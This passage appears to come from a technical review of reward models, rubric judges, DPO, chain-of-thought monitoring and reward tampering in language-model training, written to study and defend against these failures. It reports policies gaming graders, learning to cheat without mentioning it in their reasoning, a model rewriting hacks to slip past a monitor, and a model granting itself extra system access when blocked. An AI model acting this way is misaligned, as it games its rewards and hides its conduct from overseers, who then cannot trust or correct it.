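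If p is 0.01, then 100,000 comparisons give a logarithm of 7.6. Allowing a KL divergence above 7.6 leaves more room for exploiting errors without raising the limit on true reward. A million comparisons would raise the useful KL divergence only to 9.9 and would increase the limit on the gain by 14%. Collecting more data therefore lets developers allow only a little more optimisation.

Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the source of true quality. A curve based on √(log M) fitted the best achievable reward far better than curves based on M or √M. It was harder to distinguish from a log M curve, which explained 99.0% of the variation for the smallest reward model, compared with 99.2% for √(log M). They selected or reweighted answers that a fixed policy had already generated, so they have not shown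 that the rule holds when the policy is trained.

### The same problem with rubrics and judges

Rubrics are more specific than a single preference score, but recent experiments found the same rise and fall. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with GRPO on medical and scientific questions. They kept the rubrics the same and varied the judge that applied them. A panel of three stronger models from different companies, not used in training, checked the judge's decisions.

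The weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific ones. The stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92% of both. At regular intervals, the researchers looked at the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met and calculated what share all three panel members rejected.

| Judge used in training | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
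| Stronger | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of medical training with the weaker judge, about two-thirds of the policy's apparent new successes were false. That policy's score on HealthBench, a separate medical test, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with the stronger judge was still improving when training ended. The weaker judge's false credits rose by a similar amount with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters.

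Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes, but the weaker judge made about seven times as many. They accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, gave credit for points the answer only implied, or accepted a related point in place of the required one.

A stronger judge could not correct for the rubric's omissions. Judges with the rubric preferred the trained policy's answers, while judges without it preferred those from before training. After training, the answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. Many criteria rewarded an answer for mentioning something, which may have encouraged the policy to add more claims, though the evidence for this is only correlational.

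A judge's errors are more dangerous when the policy can increase them. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge's score as true quality plus bias plus random noise, and defines reward hacking as training that increases the bias. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) points out that a constant bias cannot make the judge's scores rise while true quality falls. If a judge scores every answer 0.1 too high, the policy can do nothing to increase the error, and GRPO subtracts it anyway. But if a judge overrates long answers, the policy can increase the error by writing longer ones.

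### When a KL penalty helps

A KL penalty is meant to keep the policy near answers that the reward model can score reliably, but in Gao and colleagues' experiments it helped no more than stopping training earlier would have. Policies at the same KL divergence had about the same true reward, whatever the size of the penalty. The penalty raised the measured reward at a given divergence without measurably improving quality. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend heavily on their training settings.

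The penalty's main weakness is that KL divergence measures how much the policy's probabilities change, not whether the change is good. Suppose a judge overrates answers by 0.30 when they begin with a certain phrase, which the reference model uses one time in 20. By the earlier calculation, a policy that always used the phrase would be penalized 0.15 at a coefficient of 0.05, so its net reward would still rise. A penalty large enough to prevent this would also block equally large changes that improve the answers.

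KL divergence is also a poor way to compare algorithms. Reinforcement learning reached a much higher KL divergence than best-of-N selection for the same improvement, so a KL limit that is safe for one could be far too strict or too loose for the other.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) make a broader case for limiting optimisation. They consider an agent that understands its environment and chooses the policy that scores highest on a fixed, imperfect measure of outcomes. They prove that, under certain conditions, the result is catastrophic unless the measure contains an impractically large amount of information about what its designer wants. In the same model, random behaviour is safe, and an agent with suitably limited abilities produces valuable results. Current policies are far from perfect maximisers, so the theorem is little help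 in predicting when a particular training run will go wrong.

### Retraining, ensembles and early stopping

Retraining the reward model on the policy's latest answers has the strongest support, because it corrects errors on the answers that the policy now writes. Gao and colleagues used their curve to estimate the benefit. If developers split the same total distance d into k equal rounds and train a new reward model for each, the true reward rises by:

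β · d · log k

With β = 0.5 and d = 4, two rounds add 1.39 and four rounds add 2.77. Each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount, so each additional round adds less than the one before. The estimate assumes that every round follows the same curve, and it still includes the slower progress caused by random error.

The shrinking gains that Wolf and colleagues found over four rounds fit this pattern. Razin and colleagues found that reward models trained on the policy's own answers had twice the variance of those trained only on other models' answers, so retraining could also speed up learning, besides correcting errors. The drawback is that every round needs new labels.

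An ensemble combines several reward models, either by averaging their scores or by using the lowest. If three models give an answer 9, 9 and 2, using the lowest score avoids rewarding the policy for an error that only two of them make. This fails if all three overrate the answer, which is likely when they learned from the same data. Wolf and colleagues tried combining reward models from successive rounds by averaging their scores, using the lowest score, or averaging their weights, but they report the most dramatic improvement from pooling the preference data. Eisenstein and colleagues, whose 2023 paper Aouad and colleagues cite, concluded that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

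Early stopping costs little, but developers can't use the training reward to decide when to stop. In all four of Mahmoud and colleagues' main runs, that reward was highest at or very near the end, even when quality had peaked much earlier. Checking quality with a panel of strong judges works but is expensive.

Mahmoud and colleagues therefore tested a signal that needs no judge. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, had it write answers, and measured how much less likely the same policy was to write those answers without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to follow the rubric unprompted. Within each run, the signal correlated with the panel's scores at 0.91 to 0.97, and the stopping time it indicated was within 100 steps of the panel's peak. These results are promising, but they come from four runs, and the panel used the same rubrics as the training judge, so the signal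 might miss a decline in qualities that the rubrics leave out.

Developers have to change the rubric to fix those omissions. *Rubric Dropout* hides a random selection of criteria at each training step, which makes any single flaw harder to exploit but cannot add a missing criterion. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead tries to repair a rubric's defects before training.

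## Methods that merge the reward model with the policy

Developers would not have to match the reward model to the policy if both were a single network. Some methods work toward this by updating the policy directly from preference data. Others use one model to both write answers and grade them.

### Deriving DPO

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, trains a policy on labelled pairs of answers without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived it from the usual KL-regularised objective. For one prompt x, with responses y drawn from the policy π, the objective is the average of:

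r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

To find the best policy, multiply the reference model's probability for each response by exp(r/β), then divide by a constant Z(x) so that the probabilities add up to 1:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

In terms of π*, the objective becomes:

β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on π, and the KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when π equals π*. So π* is the optimal policy. Nobody can compute it directly for a language model, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. But the formula can be solved for the reward:

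r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt. The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the difference between two answers' rewards, so this term cancels. Putting the policy in training in place of π* gives the DPO loss for a chosen answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l:

loss = −log σ(β log[π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)])

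Here σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z), and β log(π/π_ref) is the policy's implicit reward for an answer. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, any reward function can be written in this form, up to a term that depends only on the prompt. The substitution therefore does not restrict which preferences the method can express.

Suppose β is 0.1, and the reference model gives the chosen answer a probability of 0.010 and the rejected one 0.020. (Real responses have far smaller probabilities, but only the ratios matter.)

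| Policy | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Implicit rewards | Probability of the label | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0 and 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| Possible result A | 0.015 | 0.010 | 0.04 and −0.07 | 53% | 0.64 |
| Possible result B | 0.005 | 0.0002 | −0.07 and −0.46 | 60% | 0.52 |

Result B has the lowest loss, although the policy is now half as likely to write the answer people preferred. The lost probability has gone to responses that nobody compared. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) describes this as a particular risk when β is low. In its experiments, GRPO avoided the problem because any badly formatted response it generated received an immediate penalty.

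Each pair's update is also multiplied by the probability that the implicit reward assigns to the wrong order, which is 50% at the start and 40% in result B. The policy therefore learns most from the pairs it still ranks wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could cause the model's output to degenerate.

DPO needs no reward model, value model or rollouts during training. It did at least as well as PPO in the original experiments, which used models of up to 6 billion parameters.

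### Why the two routes should agree

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that DPO and training with a separate reward model lead to the same policy under three conditions. The reward model must be able to represent exactly the same reward functions as the policy's implicit reward, both methods must find the exact optimum, and the policy network must be able to represent the resulting policy.

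Both methods fit the same comparisons with the same formula. The reward model cannot contain more information about human preferences than the data it learned from, and using it to label new answers sampled from the policy adds no human judgements. On this argument, training a separate reward model uses extra computation for no benefit.

### Fresh answers

In practice, the two approaches differ in what grades the answers and when the answers are generated. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied the timing and kept the grader for each task the same. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on maths problems, using a verifier to grade the answers, and separately on user requests, using a reward model. For DPO, they paired correct answers with incorrect ones, or the highest-scoring answers with the lowest-scoring ones. Across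 runs, they changed how often they copied the policy's latest weights to the model that generated the answers.

| Method | Updates between refreshes | MATH-500 accuracy | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 47.4% | 27.3% |
| Offline DPO | Never refreshed | 53.7% | 53.2% |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 57.2% | 81.6% |
| Online DPO | 1 | 58.7% | 83.1% |
| GRPO | 1 | 58.1% | 75.2% |

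On maths, refreshing only every 100 updates worked just as well, at 58.9%. The weakness of offline DPO in these experiments therefore came from its old answers, not its loss function. *Humanline* (2025) cites earlier work that supports this, in which PPO restricted to fixed data did about as well as offline DPO. It also reports that online DPO closes much, but not all, of the gap with standard PPO.

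Online DPO, however, is no longer a merged method. A separate grader has to label the new answers, so DPO becomes another learning algorithm that can use that grader.

### When checking is easier than writing

Training on newly generated answers does not explain how a reward model could add anything when it learns from the same comparisons as the policy. Swamy and colleagues studied this with models that summarise online posts. They trained one policy with offline DPO. For the online version, they trained a reward model on the same comparisons from the same starting checkpoint, had the policy write 25 summaries per post, and ran DPO on the summaries the reward model ranked highest and lowest. With otherwise identical settings, the online version's win rate, as judged by GPT-4o, was 10 to 12 points higher across a range of dataset sizes.

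They then tested several explanations. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for online training made almost no difference, so having more training pairs did not seem to be the cause. Online training also improved the offline DPO policy when all the preference data came from a single model, which counts against the idea that reward models benefit only from more varied data.

They favour the explanation that a good summary is easier to recognise than to write. A reward model can then learn a fairly simple rule from limited data, and reinforcement learning has to search only among policies that are optimal for simple rules, whereas offline DPO searches among all policies. In support of this explanation, a reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries about as well as a reward model the same size as the policy.

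If this explanation is right, the advantage should disappear when checking is no easier than writing. The researchers tried two such cases. For two-word summaries, online training improved the win rate by at most about one point. It brought no improvement in the other case, where the reward measured word overlap with a particular reference summary. A grader would have to know that reference, and anyone who knew it could copy it out. Both results fit the prediction, but the two-word task also used GPT-4o's labels instead of human ones, and all the experiments concerned summarisation.

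### Why implicit rewards generalise differently

In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared explicit and implicit reward models as graders. They trained both from the same starting models, on the same data and with the same loss. The explicit reward model computed its score from the network's internal representation of the whole response, and the implicit one used the log-probability ratio from DPO.

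In a simple test, researchers trained explicit and implicit reward models to prefer four responses expressing agreement over four expressing disagreement. Both kinds of model ranked these responses perfectly. When the researchers reworded the responses, the explicit models still scored 100%, but the implicit models scored about 2%. Guessing would have scored 50%, so training had taught the implicit models to prefer disagreement when the responses were reworded.

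This happens because raising the probability of "Yes" at the start of a response takes probability away from other possible first words, including "Absolutely". The implicit reward can therefore fall for a response that means the same thing. An explicit reward model depends on internal representations, which tend to be similar for responses with similar meanings.

The researchers also trained six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on realistic preference data. The table gives average accuracy.

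| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Similar chat | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| | Reworded or translated chat | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Maths | Similar maths | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| | Maths answers in a different form | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Implicit rewards performed poorly on new wording, but they did no worse in new subject areas and clearly better when moving from chat to maths and code. The title's claim is therefore too broad. Sensitivity to wording is still a serious weakness in a grader, because a policy keeps producing new phrasings during training.

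Swamy and colleagues also attributed the lower accuracy of implicit rewards to the difficulty of writing good answers, but Razin, Lin and colleagues reject this part of their account. They tested it on the round-trip problem mentioned earlier, where a route is easy to check but hard to find. An implicit reward model distinguished valid routes from invalid ones 99.3% of the time, slightly better than the explicit model's 98.0%, yet the same network could not produce a single valid route. This is possible because the implicit reward measures the change in probability relative to the reference model. If training raises the probability of a correct route from one in a trillion to one in 100 billion, its log ratio rises by 2.3, but the policy will still almost never write it. The difficulty of writing good answers may still explain why the trained policies differ.

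*Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) also finds that explicit reward modelling accounts for a substantial part of the gap. It proposes a compromise in which a reward model supplies the probability that each answer is better, and the policy trains offline on those probabilities instead of win-or-lose labels.

### The case for direct methods

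In *Ultra-DPO*, He, Guo and colleagues (2026) defend direct training by arguing that human labels are more trustworthy than a reward model's estimates for unfamiliar answers. They found no consistent winner in tests with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. On one dataset, offline DPO beat the starting model in 84.3% of comparisons, against 80.9% for PPO and 81.6% for GRPO. On another, the rates were 69.1% for DPO, 72.5% for PPO and 74.2% for GRPO. DPO did better than GRPO at the same small KL divergence from the reference model.

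As DPO training continued, however, the policy kept getting better at ranking responses in unseen human comparisons while its win rate peaked and then fell, so a developer who tracked only ranking accuracy would have trained for too long.

The paper's method, Ultra-DPO, still trains on human comparisons but adds a second term that scores the policy's newly generated answers with the policy's own implicit reward. It reached 87.8% and 78.4% on the two datasets. When trained on half the human labels from the first dataset, it outperformed the other direct methods trained on all of them.

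The added term is risky because the implicit reward, β₁ log(π/π_ref), can outweigh the KL penalty, β₂ log(π/π_ref), that the method subtracts. When β₁ is larger than β₂, as in the best runs, the two combine into a KL penalty with its sign reversed, which rewards the policy for moving further from the reference model in whatever direction it has already moved. Only the human comparisons keep that direction aligned with what people want. When the researchers reduced β₂ almost to zero, the KL divergence rose sharply and the win rate fell.

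### One model that writes and grades

A model can also grade its own answers by generating text. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), an early example from Meta, a Llama 2 model wrote several answers to each prompt, scored them out of five, and trained with DPO on the best and worst. The updated model then wrote and scored the answers for the next round, so each round changed the grader along with the policy.

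Later systems usually tie the grader to outside evidence. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 (2025) judges its own answers to open-ended prompts against written rubrics, and training keeps updating its judging ability with results from tasks that have verifiable answers. In *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026), a model writes a rubric before answering and is rewarded for satisfying it. Because the model could write trivial criteria, a second reward measures the answer against a separate reference rubric. *CineEvolve* (2026) trains one model to write storyboards for video generation and to criticise them. After each round, an outside teacher model labels the flaws in new storyboards so that the critic learns about the policy's latest mistakes.

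Updating a grader on its own labels is less promising. *Keep or Roll Back?* (2026) studied driving policies that improve by training on a critic's choices. Before this training began, the critic ranked driving plans well in the cities it had learned from, but elsewhere its choices were worse than the policy's own. After the critic was updated on its own labels, the correlation between its rankings and the true scores in Boston fell to between 0.13 and 0.44. The paper recommends that a judge outside the training loop decide whether to keep or discard an updated policy.

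*MetaRubric* (2026) adapts the reward without merging it with the policy. It keeps the rubric fixed during each stage of training. After each stage, it gives more weight to criteria that the policy often fails and clarifies ambiguous ones. Developers can therefore identify which rubric applied at each stage.

### Rewards from confidence or majority vote

Some methods reward the model for being confident, or for giving the answer that most of its rollouts give, without judging its answers. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo et al., 2026) shows that these rewards mainly strengthen what the model already tends to do.

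With a majority-vote reward of 1, the optimal-policy formula above multiplies the probability of every response with the majority answer by e^(1/β) before rescaling. If the majority answer starts with a probability of p, its new probability is:

p · e^(1/β) / (p · e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

With β = 1, repeating this step from the updated policy raises an answer's probability from 40% to 64%, then 83%, then 93%. Real updates move only part of the way each time. The formula does not depend on whether the answer is correct, so the probability of a wrong majority answer grows as fast as that of a correct one.

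In experiments with a small Qwen3 model and about 17,000 maths problems, training with majority voting as the reward at first matched or beat training on the correct answers. Accuracy then fell while the measured reward kept rising. The researchers tuned five such rewards, and performance eventually declined in nearly every setting. The most stable one collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

Training failed in different ways depending on the reward formula. Rewarding the total probability of a response produced very short answers, because each extra token lowers that probability. Rewarding average confidence per token led to repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict. Training with majority voting deteriorated more slowly.

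Small datasets prevented the collapse. Training on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable for 600 steps, while training on 512 or more did not. Accuracy on other maths tests improved even when training used 32 problems chosen so that nearly all the majority answers were wrong. The researchers suggest that training on so few problems changes the model's behaviour only locally. This makes the method better suited to adapting a model to a small set of test questions than to large-scale training.

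Checking the answer itself also helped. In a number puzzle where a player combines given numbers to reach a target, the model judged whether its own solutions were correct. These judgements became less accurate around step 200 as the policy exploited mistakes in them, but their accuracy then recovered, and the policy improved throughout. Arithmetic gave the judgements a fixed standard that the model's confidence lacked, but the model still needed enough skill to apply it. A version already trained to follow instructions succeeded with both of the grading prompts tested, while the base model succeeded with only one.

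### What a separate module makes possible, and its cost

Leike and colleagues valued a separate reward model partly because it helps developers trace failures. After training with DPO, developers can still calculate an implicit reward for any answer. But the same weights determine both the score and the behaviour, so an error in one is hard to distinguish from an error in the other.

Developers can also use a separate reward model to filter data, choose among finished answers or train another policy. A frozen copy of a policy trained with DPO can do these jobs too, but it is then a separate reward model, and each score requires running both the copy and its reference model. In either case, the value of reuse is limited because a reward model can train a policy badly when the two come from different lines of models, as the earlier RewardBench 2 results show.

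The biggest drawback of merging the reward model with the policy is that the reward becomes harder to replace. If developers decide that answers should be shorter, or should never break a safety rule, they can add a verifier or a veto to a separate reward without changing the preference data. With offline DPO, they would have to relabel the answer pairs or collect new ones, because the algorithm receives only the order of the answers in each pair.

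Offline DPO needs only the policy and its reference model, while PPO needs four networks and a constant supply of rollouts. Lanchantin and colleagues used 32 GPUs to train an 8-billion-parameter policy and at least eight more to generate its answers. Semi-online training reduces this complexity by generating large batches of answers in parallel between refreshes. In their experiments, it kept almost all the benefit of fresh answers but still needed a separate grader.

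## What the grader can see and what the policy can alter

A grader can be a separate program and still read text that its designers meant to leave out of the reward. A policy that works with files and tools may also be able to change the grader or the records the grader uses. In both cases the reward function's code can be correct, because the fault lies in what each component can access.

### Why developers avoid scoring the chain of thought

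Most current language models write a chain of thought, or reasoning text, before they answer. Developers read it, or have another model read it, to look for misbehaviour, and policies in training sometimes write openly that they are going to cheat. *CoT Monitoring* (Baker et al., 2025) tested how useful this is while OpenAI was training its most advanced model at the time. GPT-4o, a weaker model prompted to look for reward hacking in coding tasks, did much better when it could read the reasoning than when it saw only the agent's actions and outputs.

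Baker and colleagues also tried lowering the reward whenever the monitor found a plan to cheat. This prevented some cheating at first, but with more training the policy still cheated often and no longer wrote about it, so the monitor missed most cases.

Suppose passing the tests earns a reward of 1, and the monitor subtracts 0.5 if the model states a plan to cheat. Suppose also that cheating always passes, while an honest attempt at a hard problem passes one time in ten. Honest work earns 0.1 on average, open cheating earns 0.5, and silent cheating earns 1. Raising the penalty to 2 gives open cheating the lowest reward, but silent cheating still earns the most.

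The position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) asks developers to consider how their decisions affect what a model's reasoning reveals. It also says that monitoring this reasoning is imperfect and lets some misbehaviour through.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview reports how well the model could disguise reward hacks from a training monitor. Anthropic took records of hacks that the monitor reliably caught and had the model rewrite them to look less suspicious. After one attempt, every hack still counted as a severe issue. When the model had up to 50 attempts and could read the monitor's reasoning between rounds, about 40% of the hacks fell below that threshold. Anthropic considers the second test unrealistically hard because Anthropic does not train against the monitor. A developer who used the monitor as a grader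 would give the policy similar feedback over far more than 50 attempts.

Pressure can also reach the policy through developers, who fix what the monitor finds and then check it again. Anthropic's solution resembles the usual split into training, validation and test sets. When the monitor reveals a problem, engineers build a simple separate test that reproduces it and try fixes on that test. The training data for the fix comes from a third source, and nobody tunes anything against the monitor itself.

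### Three accidents

Anthropic says that it doesn't train against the chain of thought, apart from some filtering of data for supervised training. In April 2026 it reported that a technical error had nevertheless given reward code access to the reasoning in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement-learning episodes. The error affected computer use through a graphical interface, office tasks and a small set of science and maths environments. Some of this reward code included preference models, which would have scored the reasoning along with the answer. The error also affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

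Anthropic does not know whether this changed Mythos Preview's reasoning significantly. In one test, researchers replaced the model's reasoning on maths problems with a paraphrase, and it solved the problems just as well, which suggests it was not hiding information in its wording. But on SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can carry out a secret side task unnoticed, the success rate in cases with long reasoning rose from about 0% to 3.8%. The exposure may have contributed, but a more capable model might have improved anyway.

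Outside critics focused on the process. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the safety research organisation Redwood Research, counts this as at least the second independent error of its kind. An earlier one had exposed fewer than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's samples, concentrated near the end of training. Redwood argues that a company that cannot carry out its own training plan will produce untrustworthy safety assessments. It also concedes that Anthropic's case for the model's safety relied little on reading the model's reasoning, so the company had less cause to protect that reasoning.

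The same post praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its rewards away from the reasoning. In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its graders had read the chain of thought while several GPT-5-series models were being trained. It had built an automatic detector for such cases and run it on past training runs. According to Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the rollouts for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

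OpenAI concluded that the damage was probably small, mainly because its graders gave much the same rewards with and without the reasoning, and because a general score for how well monitors can read the model stayed fairly constant over the affected training. OpenAI also repeated the training for a related model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found the score unaffected.

Redwood Research mostly agreed. Its reviewer wrote that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern caused by the news, but described how both measurements could miss serious damage. Suppose the policy mentions a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected rollouts, and the grader penalizes it only in those. That is 15 of every million rollouts (the reviewer wrote 150, a multiplication error). Average rewards and a general monitoring score would hardly change, yet the policy might learn never to mention the wish. The reviewer put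 the chance of this sort of suppression at perhaps 3%.

The size of the training run, which OpenAI keeps secret, determines whether so few examples could matter. OpenAI ran several experiments on how much grading it takes to change a model's reasoning, and all but one used more affected samples than any released model had. Redwood found this evidence convincing for the properties OpenAI tested, such as how confident the reasoning sounds. Rare admissions of bad intent might disappear much sooner.

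*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a Google run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details for a small run that was not part of any production model. During training, hacking-related terms in the reasoning became 61% less frequent, while solutions showed 26% more of the features associated with hacking. The share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

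If those features are a fair guide to the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start the run looked roughly like this:

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Hacks not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

Mentioned hacks fell by about 10%, much less than the suspicious words did, so the policy probably also described its hacks more briefly or more mildly. Counting only the words would have made hacking appear to be in steep decline. In a comparable run after Google hid the reasoning from the grader, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, so the penalty is the likely cause of the drop in mentions, though this compares only two small runs.

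Cheng (2026), who quoted these figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, adds that an earlier Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, could control what it wrote in its reasoning better than any current model can. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the benchmark that measures this ability did not exist yet.

In all of these cases, the share of episodes in which the grader could see the reasoning is a poor guide to the harm. A checker that receives the reasoning but compares only the final number puts no training pressure on the reasoning. Google's penalty targeted shortcuts, so honestly mentioning one could directly lower the policy's reward.

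### Testing what a grader reads

The simplest check is to read what the grader received. Redwood Research suggests that reading 100 random samples of the exact input would probably have revealed Anthropic's larger error, provided the reader knew what to look for. That error affected 8% of episodes, so the chance that 100 random episodes would include no affected ones is about 1 in 4,000. The earlier error affected only 0.01% of episodes, so a reader checking 100 samples would have about a 1% chance of finding it, and would need about 30,000 for a 95% chance. Redwood therefore suggests concentrating some of the audit on influential parts of training, such as the end.

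A second check, which can be automated, is to take a finished rollout, change only the chain of thought, and score it again. With a rule-based checker, any change in the reward proves that the reasoning affects it. A model judge is harder to test because its scores vary even when the response stays the same. For example, if those scores have a standard deviation of 1 point and the reasoning shifts the average by 0.1, engineers need about 800 pairs of scores before the shift is twice its standard error.

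Some of the edits should add or remove the kind of admission that monitors are meant to detect, such as "I will skip the hard part". Adding that sentence might change a grader's score sharply even if rewording a calculation has no effect, and random paraphrases would not reveal this sensitivity.

Redwood guesses that the problem at Anthropic arose because many groups were building training environments separately and nobody was responsible for checking all of them. The design of current software makes this plausible. In Prime Intellect's library, the reward function receives the whole record of a rollout, and each environment's developer decides which parts to use. A single step that removes the reasoning before any reward code runs would be easier to audit than hundreds of separate reward functions.

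Removing it does not protect the reasoning completely. Redwood's researchers suspect that Anthropic's models reveal less in their reasoning than OpenAI's do, and that the accidents are not the main reason. The researchers think these models sometimes reason in the answer, where graders are supposed to look, and don't distinguish sharply between the reasoning and the answer, so what they learn about one carries over to the other. A new model can also pick up guarded reasoning from an older one if developers train it on the older model's outputs.

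### Pressure from the KL penalty

The learning algorithm can influence a model's reasoning even when no grader reads it. In preliminary experiments from 2026, researchers trained open-weight models on programming problems so hard that the models solved fewer than 2% of them. The prompt described known weaknesses in the tests and asked the model not to exploit them, but the solution earned reward only for passing the tests.

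The models learned to exploit the weaknesses anyway. Without a KL penalty, a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model usually described the exploit in its reasoning. In all three repetitions, adding the penalty made the model more likely to cheat without mentioning it. A Qwen model of the same size often left its cheating out of its reasoning even without the penalty, and almost always did with it.

The penalty covers the reasoning as well as the answer. The earlier formula for the optimal policy implies that two responses with the same reward keep the relative odds they had in the reference model. Suppose the reference model plans an exploit in its reasoning in 1 of every 1,000 rollouts, and carries it out half the time. In the other 999, its reasoning contains no such plan, but it still produces the exploit in one case in 500. Silent exploits are then about four times as common as open ones. If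 training raises the probability of both by the same factor, about 80% of the resulting policy's exploits will be silent, even though no grader gave a lower reward for the open ones.

This works only if the policy can find the exploit without writing out the steps. If the policy needs written reasoning to earn the reward, training on that reward preserves the reasoning. The exploits in these experiments were easy, and the same few worked on every problem, so harder exploits might be more visible in the written reasoning.

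Applying the KL penalty only to the final code roughly halved the rate of silent cheating. Deducting a little reward whenever a judge found that the reasoning did not match the code made the reasoning honest. However, this method grades the chain of thought, and longer training might teach the policy to satisfy the judge in some other way. The measurements also came from a language model. It isn't known how many leading developers use a KL penalty when they train reasoning models. If they do, a promise not to grade the reasoning would not be enough to show that training doesn't affect it.

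### Reward tampering

In all these cases the policy changed only its own text. An agent with access to files, tools or people may also be able to change the process that produces its reward. Researchers call this reward tampering. For example, an agent tampers if it edits the test that grades its code, but if it writes a faulty program that passes a weak test, it is exploiting the existing reward function.

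Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, analysed this with causal diagrams, which have an arrow from each variable to the ones it affects. An agent has an incentive to control a variable if it can influence that variable and gain reward by doing so. On the diagram, this appears as a path from the agent's action, through the variable, to the reward. A coding agent rewarded for passing tests might have several such paths:

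- action → program → test results → reward
- action → test file → test results → reward
- action → record of the results → reward

Designers intend only the first. The second is tampering with the reward function, and the third is tampering with its input. If the reward comes from a model that keeps learning from people, the agent might also influence those people to give feedback that is easier to satisfy.

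The paper's remedies work by removing arrows. To protect the reward function, the designer can have the agent judge all future outcomes by the current function. The coding agent would then judge outcomes by the original tests, so it would gain nothing by editing the file. But an agent that plans ahead may then want to stop people from changing its reward function, because a changed function would lead it to abandon its current aims. Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that avoids this by planning as if the current function will always apply. This agent has no reason to change or defend the function, though it may start work that it will drop after the next change.

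One suggested defense against input tampering is to base the reward on everything known about the situation, not just the latest reading. If an agent covers a camera, earlier observations still show what the cover hides.

The analysis depends on a complete diagram. If an agent can write to a folder that everyone believed was locked, the diagram is missing a path to the reward. Engineers try to block these paths with access controls, such as keeping the tests on a machine that the agent can't reach, and they search for paths they have missed. Anthropic checks its environments for faults before training. It found and fixed many problems this way for Mythos Preview, but not all of them in time. When something blocked its work during training, the model sometimes gave itself more access to the system it was running on.

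Anthropic later added environments that penalise this and related behaviour. These environments don't reward the model for completing the task, because doing so could have taught it to do the same things more discreetly.

### Decoupled approval

If the paths can't all be blocked, the learning algorithm can be changed to remove the incentive to tamper. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) proposed one way in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*. A supervisor rates an action, taking its likely long-term effects into account, and the algorithm trains on this approval alone, without adding up later rewards. At each step the policy produces two actions independently. The agent carries out one, the supervisor rates the other, and the algorithm reinforces or discourages only the rated action.

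Suppose the policy does the task 90% of the time and tampers with the recorded rating 10% of the time. The supervisor gives a rating of 1 for doing the task and 0 for tampering, but whenever the policy tampers, the recorded rating becomes 10.

| Rated action | Average rating, same action taken | Average rating, decoupled |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 1 | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9 |
| Tamper | 10 | 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.0 |

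In the ordinary arrangement, tampering beats work by 9 points. With decoupling, work wins by 0.9, because a corrupted rating is equally likely to go to either action. In general, if the agent tampers with probability p and the recorded rating is then c, the expected update is:

(1 − p) · E[∇ log π(a) · d(a)] + p · c · E[∇ log π(a)]

Here a is the rated action and d(a) is its true rating. The last average is always zero because the policy's probabilities add up to 1. Tampering therefore makes learning slower and noisier but does not change its direction.

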